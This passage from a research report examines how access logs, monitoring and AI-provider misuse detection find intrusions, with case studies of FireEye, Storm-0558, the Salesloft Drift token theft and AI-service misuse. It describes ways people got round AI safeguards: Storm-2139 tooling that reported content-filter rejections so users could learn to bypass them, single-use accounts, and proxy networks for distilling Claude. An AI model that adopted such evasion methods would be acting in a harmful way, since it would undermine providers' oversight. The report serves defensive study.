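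The Los Alamos data also contain only one simulated intrusion, and almost all the malicious logins came from the same computer. A detector that catches few of those logins might still be enough to discover the intrusion, because analysts could start from one correct alert and find the rest. But a good result might depend on something unusual about that computer, and results from a single intrusion don't show how well a detector would do on others.

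Larroche also found that some earlier studies of OpTC, a dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA, had labelled all traffic from compromised machines as malicious, about 25,000 connections. Manual checking identified only 249 as lateral movement, and on these EULER, Argus and a third detector did about as well as chance. An earlier labelling method, which traced connections from programs already known to be malicious, had found only 15 of the 249. It missed the others partly because half the workstations and all the servers had no system logs, and partly because Windows' own services made some of the connections on the attackers' behalf.

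### Invented insiders and volunteer attackers

An intruder who stays within an employee's permissions behaves much like an insider. Most experiments on insiders use the CERT data from Carnegie Mellon University, which are entirely synthetic. The data cover logins, file access, email, web use and devices, and include personality scores for each employee. According to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), researchers rely on them because there is no comprehensive public dataset from a real organisation.

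*Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (2021) describes a popular version of the dataset that covers 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, over about 500 days. That is 7% of the workforce, surely far more than in a normal company. *Lateral Movement Detection via Time-aware Subgraph Classification on Authentication Logs* (2024) uses another version, which has 4,000 users but only 470 labelled events, from five types of attack.

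The software that created the innocent employees draws their actions at random from fixed probabilities. This makes them more predictable than real people, so a detector may raise far fewer false alarms than it would in a real company. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that nothing guarantees that the different logs agree, which is a serious flaw for testing detectors that join logs. The data also lack anomalies at the sign-in service. *Chimera* (2025) notes that datasets of this type commonly omit network traffic and low-level system logs. Both papers offer newer data that fill some of these gaps, but those data are also simulated.

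Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, tested a detector on real people at Google, which has used it since 2018. Facade reads records of access to documents, database tables and internal services. It describes each employee by colleagues, meetings and code reviews, and each document by who has opened it before. To train it without examples of attacks, the researchers mixed real accesses with false ones, which they made by pairing one employee's description with another's access. In theory, this teaches the model to rank accesses by a quantity called lift:

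lift = P(access given the employee's description) / P(access)

Suppose one in 10,000 accesses across the company is to a particular contract. If the share is one in 100 among people like the sales employee, the lift is 100. If the share is one in a million among chip designers, the lift is 0.01, and a chip designer who opens the contract looks suspicious. Opening a document that few people open is therefore not suspicious in itself.

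Fifteen Google employees spent two weeks using their own accounts to look for sensitive information outside their normal work. Facade ranked all employees daily by their activity over the previous week. If analysts had checked the top ten each day, they would have found three or four of the fifteen. That is far below Hopper's catch rate, but the test was arguably more realistic, because the volunteers chose their own methods and had to be picked out from more than 100,000 employees. The result holds only if analysts recognise an attacker whenever they check one.

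Facade also tolerated some attacks in its training data. When Kantchelian and colleagues added copies of the volunteers' attack activity to the training data and labelled them normal, the detector could still find some of the attack after four copies, but did worse than chance after 256. Facade cannot detect misuse that looks like the employee's everyday work. It would probably miss an intruder who opens only the sales employee's own customer files, but might catch one who opens files from unfamiliar teams.

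### The value of joining more logs

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested the value of joining logs in a simulated company modelled on Google's published designs. It has 200 people, 23 services and 35 sources of logs, and the 26 types of attack leave evidence in up to three layers of the system. Each suspicious signal has a weight, w, between 0 and 1, which is lower for rules that often fire. The signal raises the risk score, r, of the account or machine concerned:

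new r = 1 - (1 - r) × (1 - w)

Two signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession give a risk of 0.75, above the alert level of 0.7. In the graph version, a signal also adds 40% of its weight to accounts, machines and services that appear in the same events. A signal of weight 0.5 about a laptop would add 0.2 to a service the laptop had contacted.

With a limit of ten false alarms a day, spreading risk through the graph raised the catch rate for attacks that crossed several layers from 62% to 81%. The underlying signals were the same, so the gain came from knowing which accounts, devices and services were connected. However, the simulated company had every log and identifier, and few real companies do. When Canale ran the detectors on the Los Alamos logins, with no other logs and no tables linking identities, the detectors found red-team activity only once within the false-alarm limit. This suggests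 that relying on one log is risky, but it doesn't show how much the missing sources mattered, because the network and the attacks were also different.

Canale also added a language model, Gemini 4, to review alerts as the last step. Fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, so the model could not dismiss them. The complete system caught 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17% of attacks of types not used to tune it. In a separate test without such rules, language models dismissed about 90% of the false alarms they reviewed, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks.

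The detectors need very different amounts of information:

| Study | What the detector needs to see | Attacks in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Logins between machines, machine types and laptop owners | 326 simulated attacks and one by a red team | 94.5% caught, with about nine false alarms a day |
| King and Huang | Source, destination and time of each login | One red-team campaign | 86% of malicious links caught, with about 0.5% of alerts right |
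| Kantchelian and colleagues | Access to documents, tables and services, plus employees' working relationships | 15 volunteers | Three or four found with ten checks a day |
| Canale | 35 log sources and inventories of devices, services and software | 26 simulated types | 61% caught, with 5.8 false alarms a day |

These results do not support ranking the detectors, because the studies count different things. A malicious link is only part of an attack, and a volunteer at Google is harder to find than an invented intruder in a company of 200. Comparisons within one study are better evidence of the value of visibility. Hopper's comparison using corrected machine records is the cleanest, because only the records changed, but the corrections affected just nine attacks at one company.

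### Program accounts and AI agents

Hopper and Facade largely leave out the accounts that programs use. Facade depends on information about meetings and coworkers, so it does not apply to service accounts or AI agents, as Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge. Hopper filters out about 30 automated links that produced more than 16 million logins and generally ignores employees' direct logins to approved service accounts. Some of the Los Alamos studies also removed accounts that belong to computers. Larroche argues against removing these accounts because intruders can use them.

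Such filters greatly reduce false alarms, but they could hide an intruder who takes over an AI assistant. Hopper treats a link as routine automation if it occurs at least 24 times a day on average, appears on at least half of all days and uses an account that isn't an employee's. An assistant that logs in to the document server every half hour would meet these criteria. Once the security team had approved the link, Hopper would ignore any login over it, including an intruder's.

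This matters more as non-human accounts multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that service accounts, keys, agents and similar identities outnumber people many times over, and that organisations govern them less well than people's accounts. Staff often create them outside the normal process for new accounts and forget them when a project ends.

Canale's simulation is an exception, because it includes attacks through program identities, such as a service that starts calling a function it has never called. A conventional program may be easier to profile than a person, since it tends to repeat the same actions. An agent is probably harder to profile, because its actions depend on what each user asks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that detecting gradual changes in an agent requires a baseline covering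 many sessions, which current systems for deploying agents do not maintain.

An operator also has to know that an agent exists before building a baseline for it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for agents that employees run on company devices without approval. The detector looks for programs that both connect to a model provider and do things such as open a command shell. Neither sign is enough on its own; ordinary chat programs, for example, connect to model providers too. The detector also checks settings and installation records for agents that are not running at the time.

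The Dropbox, Los Alamos and CERT records predate today's AI agents, so researchers can use them to test whether a detector catches someone using an administrator's stolen password, but not to measure how often an agent's ordinary work would set off a false alarm.

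## What AI providers see in real use

AI providers have the records that those older datasets lack. They can see what people and agents ask current models to do, which accounts send the requests, and how those accounts connect and pay. They publish little of this, mostly summaries of ordinary use and descriptions of misuse they have stopped. Outside researchers can't see the logs, but some have set up fake AI services and recorded who tried to use them.

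### How Clio summarises conversations

A classifier looks for the kinds of misuse its developers anticipated. To find others, Anthropic built Clio, which groups conversations by subject and shows analysts the groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe roughly these steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and summarises what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
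2. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into groups. It starts with a chosen number of central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
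4. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map. They see descriptions and totals but not conversations.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 at 2024 prices. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of them, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. That test covered accidental leaks, whereas *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might deliberately extract private information from Clio.

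To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%, a drop the researchers attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness about them. They also checked 200 real conversations by hand and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some requests. These tests show that Clio sorts conversations well by topic, which is easier than recognising misuse.

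For safety investigations, Anthropic skips steps 3 and 5, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to get sexual role-play. Staff could see the similarity in the text, but they needed the account records to establish that the users were coordinating.

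Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine what a user intends. It may miss people who misstate their purpose or who divide a task among different models. It also finds only patterns that many conversations share, so it isn't useful for detecting a single extreme case. Anthropic therefore treats Clio's results as leads and doesn't automatically ban accounts based on them.

### Evidence in the text and in the account

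Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In several of them, the company combined the two kinds of evidence. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes severe and lasting pain, so that it would spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

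The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to hide its location, and used a zero-data-retention service, which does not store prompts, to hide its content. But its developers had also used Claude to build the platform, through accounts outside that service, and their requests mentioned academic researchers as customers. Anthropic banned the accounts it found. The operator returned within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through other companies with zero-retention agreements.

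In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, work that can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. The biology classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, so it let most of this work through, as Anthropic intended. Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, not for the content of their requests. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling such cases "an incredibly nuanced situation".

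Account evidence can identify people who shouldn't have access, but breaking a regional rule is weak evidence that they are doing harm. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A single conversation sometimes contains almost no evidence of misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. The instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was deceiving its customers and charging them for messages. Most of the Claude accounts involved belonged to proxy networks, which relay traffic to hide where it comes from. Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often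 catches such accounts.

Examining accounts one at a time can also fail. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for one conversation, made one small improvement to the malware, and then switched to a new account. A baseline for each account would have been useless because none had any history. Investigators have to link the accounts to see the whole project, perhaps by recognising the same program in successive conversations.

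Some evidence comes from outside the provider's logs. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study on phishing, mentions a ChatGPT account whose registration email had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In another case study with the same main title, *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI connected accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. Investigators can also start with a conversation and search the web for matching activity. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), they found online activity consistent with some of the tactics a user had described to ChatGPT.

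Other users give themselves away. Accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed details of their own influence operation. Careless users are easier to catch, so they are probably overrepresented in published cases.

Shared content alone is weak evidence that two operations are connected. OpenAI's *Tech and Tariffs* describes an account from one influence operation that had posted the same images as accounts from another. OpenAI judged this insufficient to establish a connection.

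### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest published example of linked accounts involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders from copying Claude this way. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

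That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account. Liu, Guo and Dong's detector of model copying mostly used batches of 1,500 queries, so an average account would not have filled one. Many of the prompts also looked harmless. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

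The DeepSeek accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic traced some of them to individual researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

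Linking accounts has its own base-rate problem. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs of accounts. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some detail, such as a network address, about 500,000 innocent pairs will share it. If the provider requires a second, independent match that is equally rare, it should expect less than one innocent pair. But matches are often not independent. Colleagues in one office may share a network address, a company card and working hours, so the provider also needs evidence to tell a business from a network of fake accounts.

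By September 2026 Anthropic had described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and given totals for five of them. Some of the account counts in the table cover only part of a campaign.

| Company | Exchanges | Period | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
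| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | – |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | More than 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. Xiaomi's averaged fewer than 270 per account in total over 20 days. A per-account volume limit might therefore catch Alibaba's campaign but would probably miss Xiaomi's.

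Bans had a limited effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies relied on the same proxy services. Linking accounts may therefore identify the proxy service but not the customer who sent a particular request. A shared key creates the same problem inside a company. If the proxy service uses stolen keys, its requests are logged under the keys' legitimate owners instead.

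Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, and that other companies had seen the same activity in some of the February cases. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and cites the findings to support export controls on AI chips. Outsiders can't check the attributions without the account records.

### Decoy AI services

A honeypot is a decoy service with no legitimate users, which researchers set up to see who tries to use it. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis imitated Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own computers. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default, so anyone who can reach an Ollama server can use it.

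The researchers ran four fake servers, with no model behind them, for 84 days until 20 September 2026. Two were in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one server gave fixed answers, while the other remembered a visitor's earlier requests and could do simple sums. The four servers logged 290,887 requests in total from 2,793 network addresses.

| What visitors tried to do | Requests | Share |
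|---|---|---|
| Find out which models or software version the server had | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Send text to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most prompts were tests, such as a multiplication or a request to repeat a number, which visitors probably used to check whether a model was working. Only 19 prompts asked for harmful content, such as a recipe for methamphetamine. A few visitors clearly attacked the server. For example, 55 download requests contained file paths to data such as stored cloud passwords and private keys, and some visitors tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency.

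The number of requests is a poor measure of the threat. The simpler servers received 2.3 times as many requests as the more elaborate ones, although about the same number of addresses contacted each type. One address sent 63,690 requests. The number of addresses is also an unreliable count of attackers, because one person can use many. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four servers, which could mean that few people were scanning widely or that people divided the scanning among many addresses.

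Not every visitor is hostile. Elzer and colleagues note that research services routinely scan the internet and that their traffic looks much like an attacker's first steps. In *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs*, the security company GreyNoise reports recording 91,403 "attack sessions" on its fake Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. It identified two campaigns, but SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that GreyNoise believes security researchers were behind one of them.

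An open server is also poorly suited to studying stolen credentials, because nobody needs a credential to use it. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) distinguishes decoys that anyone can find by scanning from imitations of commercial AI services that visitors reach with a key. With the second type, researchers can plant a key and watch for its first use. A company could do the same by leaving a fake key in its document store. No legitimate program would use the key, so any attempt to use it would be much stronger evidence of an intrusion than an unfamiliar laptop.

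Hammouchi and Lenzini also warn of a fault that could affect any operator's access records. A common way of running software in containers (isolated packages that hold a program and everything it needs) replaces each visitor's network address with that of an internal gateway. There is no error message and the log looks complete, but every entry contains the same wrong address.

### Estimating what providers miss

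Providers can count only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. Readers can't tell what share of all such networks that is without knowing how many the company missed. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable, not as typical. The increase in reported copying since February could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

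Each provider also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Zero-retention agreements further limit what providers can see, since staff can't review text the provider never stored.

Clio provides one of the few published checks on what safety classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, then compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across groups of conversations, the ratings and flags had a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of a group of unrestricted role-play conversations on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged people seeking advice on their CVs. But the comparison treats Claude's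 ratings as correct, so it can't reveal misuse that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

An outside auditor could do better with access to a random sample of sessions that the provider did not flag. Suppose a service has 100,000 such sessions a day. The auditor reviews 1,000 of the 10,000 that scored highest for suspicion and finds five malicious ones, which suggests about 50 in that group. The auditor then reviews 1,000 of the other 90,000 and finds none. At 95% confidence, those 90,000 could still contain up to about 270 malicious sessions, so most of the uncertainty is about the sessions with lower suspicion scores.

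A second method is to plant attacks. Testers could misuse the live service from accounts the monitoring staff don't know about. If the staff caught 30 of 50 attacks, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 45% to 74%. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack the testers chose.

The auditor could also compare detection methods, in the way that ecologists estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing them. Suppose content monitoring finds 60 malicious networks, account monitoring finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. If the methods are independent, the estimated total is:

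60 × 80 / 40 = 120

The two lists contain 100 different networks between them, so about 20 remain undetected. This estimate will be too low if blatant operations tend to set off both methods, or if a detection by one method prompts staff to use the other, as when the blocked chikungunya request prompted an investigation of accounts. The auditor would therefore need to know what first drew attention to each case and any changes to the detectors during the period.

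None of these methods works well if the reviewer can't recognise an intrusion. To tell an intruder from the sales employee, the auditor would also need sign-in and device records from the employee's company, which the AI provider may not have. The auditor might also have to ask the employee which requests were hers.

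## Intrusions that access records revealed or missed

After a known intrusion, investigators can check what evidence the logs contained and whether anyone acted on it. Five published cases allow at least part of this check. Two involved ordinary corporate networks and email. In the other three, intruders used an AI service without permission or stole the credentials of an AI product. The questions for each case are what the intruder held, which record showed it, who noticed, how long that took, and what was missing.

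### A second phone at FireEye

FireEye, a US security company, discovered an intruder in its own network in late November 2020. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the first sign was an alert that a second phone had been registered to an employee's account to receive sign-in codes. Employees often register another phone when a popular new model comes out. FireEye's staff asked the employee anyway, and he had not registered it.

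The alert had looked trivial. In Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, Mandia calls it a "severity-zero alert" and explains that, apart from the phone, the intruder used the network just as employees do.

A new phone is only weak evidence of an intrusion, but staff can quickly get much stronger evidence by asking the employee whether the phone is theirs. Suppose a large company sees 300 new phones in a month and one belongs to an intruder. Only one in 300 alerts would be correct. If each call takes five minutes, staff can check all 300 phones in 25 hours, and honest employees will rarely deny owning their phones. Staff must use a channel that the intruder doesn't control, so they can't ask by sending a message to the new phone.

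The alert showed FireEye that someone was inside its network but not how they had got in. More than 100 employees investigated and found that the intruder had taken tools FireEye uses to test its customers' defences. When other leads ran out, they took apart Orion, a program from the software company SolarWinds that FireEye ran on its servers, and found malicious code hidden in SolarWinds' updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and the next day published ways to detect the code.

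According to Mandia, the intruders had breached dozens of organisations and left thousands more vulnerable. The victims did not know until law enforcement or a business partner told them. Mandia did not tell Congress when the intruders first entered FireEye, so nobody can calculate from his testimony how long the company took to detect the intrusion.

The same intruders left different evidence at another victim. *How the SolarWinds Hackers Bypassed Duo's Multi-Factor Authentication* (Schneier, 2020) quotes the security firm Volexity, which was already investigating there when it saw the intruder open a mailbox that required a second factor. The mail server logged a normal username and password but no request for the second factor. Duo, the service that should have requested it, logged no sign-in attempt. Duo's log would have looked normal on its own, because the missing entry was noticeable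 only when compared with a log that showed the sign-in.

### Mailbox logs at the US State Department

The best-documented case is the theft of US government email in 2023. The main source is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), for which a panel of government and private-sector experts interviewed Microsoft, several victims and other cloud companies.

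The intruders were a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and that several sources link to the Chinese government. They could make their own sign-in tokens, so they did not need to steal any. A sign-in service marks each token with a digital signature, and other services accept any token whose signature is valid. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with that key open business mailboxes too. The group could therefore read almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, without a password. It entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

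The State Department detected the intrusion through a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Its security staff had listed the applications that normally used the department's mailboxes and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when the pattern of access changed. Each alert included the application's identifier and the mailbox concerned. Staff saw anomalies on 15 June 2023 and several alerts the next day. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before. Staff rated the activity as moderate, investigated it, and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. By 19 June they knew someone had entered six accounts, including those of people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

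Detection can reasonably be said to have taken either two days or about a month. The department told the FBI that the intruder had been in its official mailboxes from 13 June, two days before the first anomalies, but Microsoft dated the start of the wider campaign to 15 May. Even the May date is uncertain, because it depended on logs normally kept for 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

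MailItemsAccessed was available only with a premium licence, which few if any other victims had. The Commerce Department learned of its own intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the theft to 21 June, but audit logs later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft then switched on premium logging for Commerce, but this could record only new activity because Microsoft had never collected the earlier data. UK victims also lacked records of earlier activity, so NCSC could not verify what Microsoft told it about that period. NCSC spent two days gathering victims' phones and other devices because it wrongly suspected that the intruder was stealing tokens from them.

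Organisations would have needed to analyse the log as well as pay for it. The Board heard that few analysed it in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to. The State Department's rules drew on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access.

Microsoft could also have detected the intrusion without any customer's help. The forged tokens had not come from its identity system, and the Board concluded that an alert for tokens that did not fit how that system generates them would probably have stopped or revealed the attack. After Microsoft disabled the key, any further use of it had to be malicious, much as with a decoy key. Storm-0558 kept trying to use it, which helped Microsoft determine how far the intrusion had spread.

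Microsoft never found out how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer and a dishonest insider, but did not have the logs to confirm any of them.

### Stolen keys for Microsoft's AI service

In the next case, which involved an AI service directly, the generated content was the first sign of an intrusion. According to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content with the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft learned that the keys were stolen only when it investigated. These are allegations in a lawsuit against a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, not findings by a court.

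The scheme let people use stolen keys without handling them. They typed a description of an image into a program called de3u. The program sent the request to a proxy server, which forwarded it to Microsoft with a stolen key attached, then collected the image. The software also reported when Microsoft's filters rejected a prompt, so people in the network could learn to get around them. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

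Microsoft's logs would have listed these requests under the paying customers whose keys were stolen. The complaint describes classifiers that score prompts and images, and a system that looks for customers with frequent or severe violations. Its account of the discovery does not specify whether either of these detected the misuse.

Microsoft alleges that three of the defendants used the stolen access but says they did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. It added them to the lawsuit later, as newly discovered users of a network it was already investigating. Even a perfect content classifier would have had nothing to flag in their use. The same would probably be true of someone who steals a key only to avoid paying for the service.

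Azure normally stores prompts and generated content for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but approved customers can opt out. This leaves a gap in content monitoring like the one that zero-retention agreements create at Anthropic.

The complaint does not give a date for the first thefts, so it is unclear how long the network operated before Microsoft noticed. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that members collected exposed credentials from public sources. A key can be exposed when, for example, a programmer leaves it in published code. The complaint, however, describes the exact method used to obtain all the keys as unknown. A customer might have spotted the theft by checking which addresses used its key, but in Microsoft's account, Microsoft discovered it.

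### Tokens from the Salesloft Drift chatbot

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, lets companies connect it to other services, including Salesforce, which many of them use to store customer records. Each connection to Salesforce uses a token that lets Drift enter the company's Salesforce system without a person signing in.

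In August 2025 an intruder used stolen copies of these tokens to take data directly from Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts to between 8 and 18 August and conclude that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys that people had typed into customer records. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the intruder manipulated the chatbot, so a monitor reading Drift's conversations would probably have found nothing wrong.

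Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company, published an unusually detailed timeline of its own case. Times are in UTC.

| Date in August 2025 | What happened at Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | The intruder signs in to Salesforce with Drift's credential and lists the types of data there |
| 13th | Studies the format of customer support cases and runs a broad query on them |
| 14th | Counts accounts, contacts and users, and looks up the system's usage limits |
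| 16th | Returns after nearly 48 hours and counts the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 | Signs in from a new address and copies the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20th | Salesloft revokes Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| 23rd | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare |

Cloudflare learned of the intrusion 11 days after it began and six days after the theft. It could still reconstruct what happened from its records, even though the intruder had deleted the export job. In the stolen text, it found 104 access tokens for its own services that customers had included in support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

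Before the theft, the logs showed requests to list every type of data in the system and count all the support cases. A chatbot that normally creates and updates records would have little reason to make such requests. Larsen and colleagues also list the names of programs the intruder used to connect, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". An analyst who saw these clues on the 13th would have had about four days to respond.

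The intruder's network addresses were less useful clues. The first belonged to Amazon's cloud, where SecurityWeek reports that Drift also ran, so a rule that checked only which company owned the address might have accepted it. The second belonged to another cloud company, DigitalOcean, but the intruder signed in from it only 33 seconds before starting the export, which was too little time for an analyst to read an alert and act.

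Okta's *The Salesloft incident* describes how Okta, which sells sign-in services, allowed connections to its Salesforce system only from approved addresses. This restriction blocked an intruder who tried to connect with a stolen Drift token. Okta's logs held evidence of the attempts, but Okta found it only when it searched for it after hearing about the breach elsewhere.

Knowing which applications were connected also helped. Elastic, a software company, received no notification that it was affected, but it investigated because it knew it used Drift. It found that the intruder might have had access to one email account.

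The earlier part of the intrusion, at Salesloft itself, lasted much longer. SecurityWeek reports that the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code and added a guest user, a change much like the second phone at FireEye. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Salesloft did not revoke them until 20 August, roughly five months after the first access. CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

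Neither Google nor Cloudflare explains what first alerted Salesloft and Salesforce. Cloudflare says only that the two companies reported unusual activity related to Drift. Salesloft says it has since improved its logging to better detect threats. This suggests the old logging had gaps, but it does not show that better logs would have caught this intruder.

The same method worked again within months. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that intruders began stealing tokens from Gainsight, another application that connects to Salesforce, in late October 2025 and used them to enter an undisclosed number of customers' systems.

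### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

From 7 April 2026, a group used Claude Mythos Preview without permission through a contractor's environment. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations. Bloomberg made the incident public on 21 April, but this two-week gap does not show how long detection took. Anthropic or the contractor could have noticed the access sooner, or could have learned of it from a reporter.

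Members of the group described their activities to reporters. These statements are useful leads but weak evidence of how much the group used the model or what for, because only the logs could confirm them. Confirmation from Anthropic that an incident took place would not verify every detail of the group's account.

Access through a contractor's environment also splits the records between two companies. The model's provider sees the requests, but the contractor may be the only one with the sign-in and device records needed to distinguish an outsider from its own workers.

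### What the five cases have in common

| Incident | What the intruder held | What first drew attention | Who noticed | Time until then | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireEye | An employee's account, with a second phone added | The phone's registration | FireEye | Unknown | Evidence of how the intruder got in |
| State Department | A key for making valid tokens | Unusual application access to mailboxes | State Department | Two days for its own mailboxes, a month or more for the campaign | Mailbox logs at other victims, and logs of the key's theft |
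| Storm-2139 | Customers' keys | Prohibited content | Microsoft | Unknown | When and how the thefts took place |
| Salesloft Drift | Tokens for customers' Salesforce systems | Unusual activity related to Drift | Salesloft and Salesforce, who told Cloudflare | 11 days at Cloudflare | Someone to act on the logs before the theft |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Access through a contractor's environment | Unclear | Unclear | Public after 14 days | A clear account of which record, if any, showed the access |

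In all five cases, the system accepted the intruder's access as valid. Stricter credential checks would not have exposed the forged tokens used at the State Department, for example, unless Microsoft had also checked whether it had issued them.

### Did access records cause the detection?

At FireEye and the State Department, they did. Each organisation received an alert about access, investigated it, and found an intruder.

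The State Department's case is the stronger of the two because it allows a comparison. The same group used the same method against 22 organisations, and the State Department, which had both the premium log and a rule to analyse it, noticed first. CISA also recreated the way the intruder copied email and concluded that the intruder could not have avoided creating entries in MailItemsAccessed. With that log, the Commerce Department would have had evidence from 6 June, ten days before the State Department's alerts.

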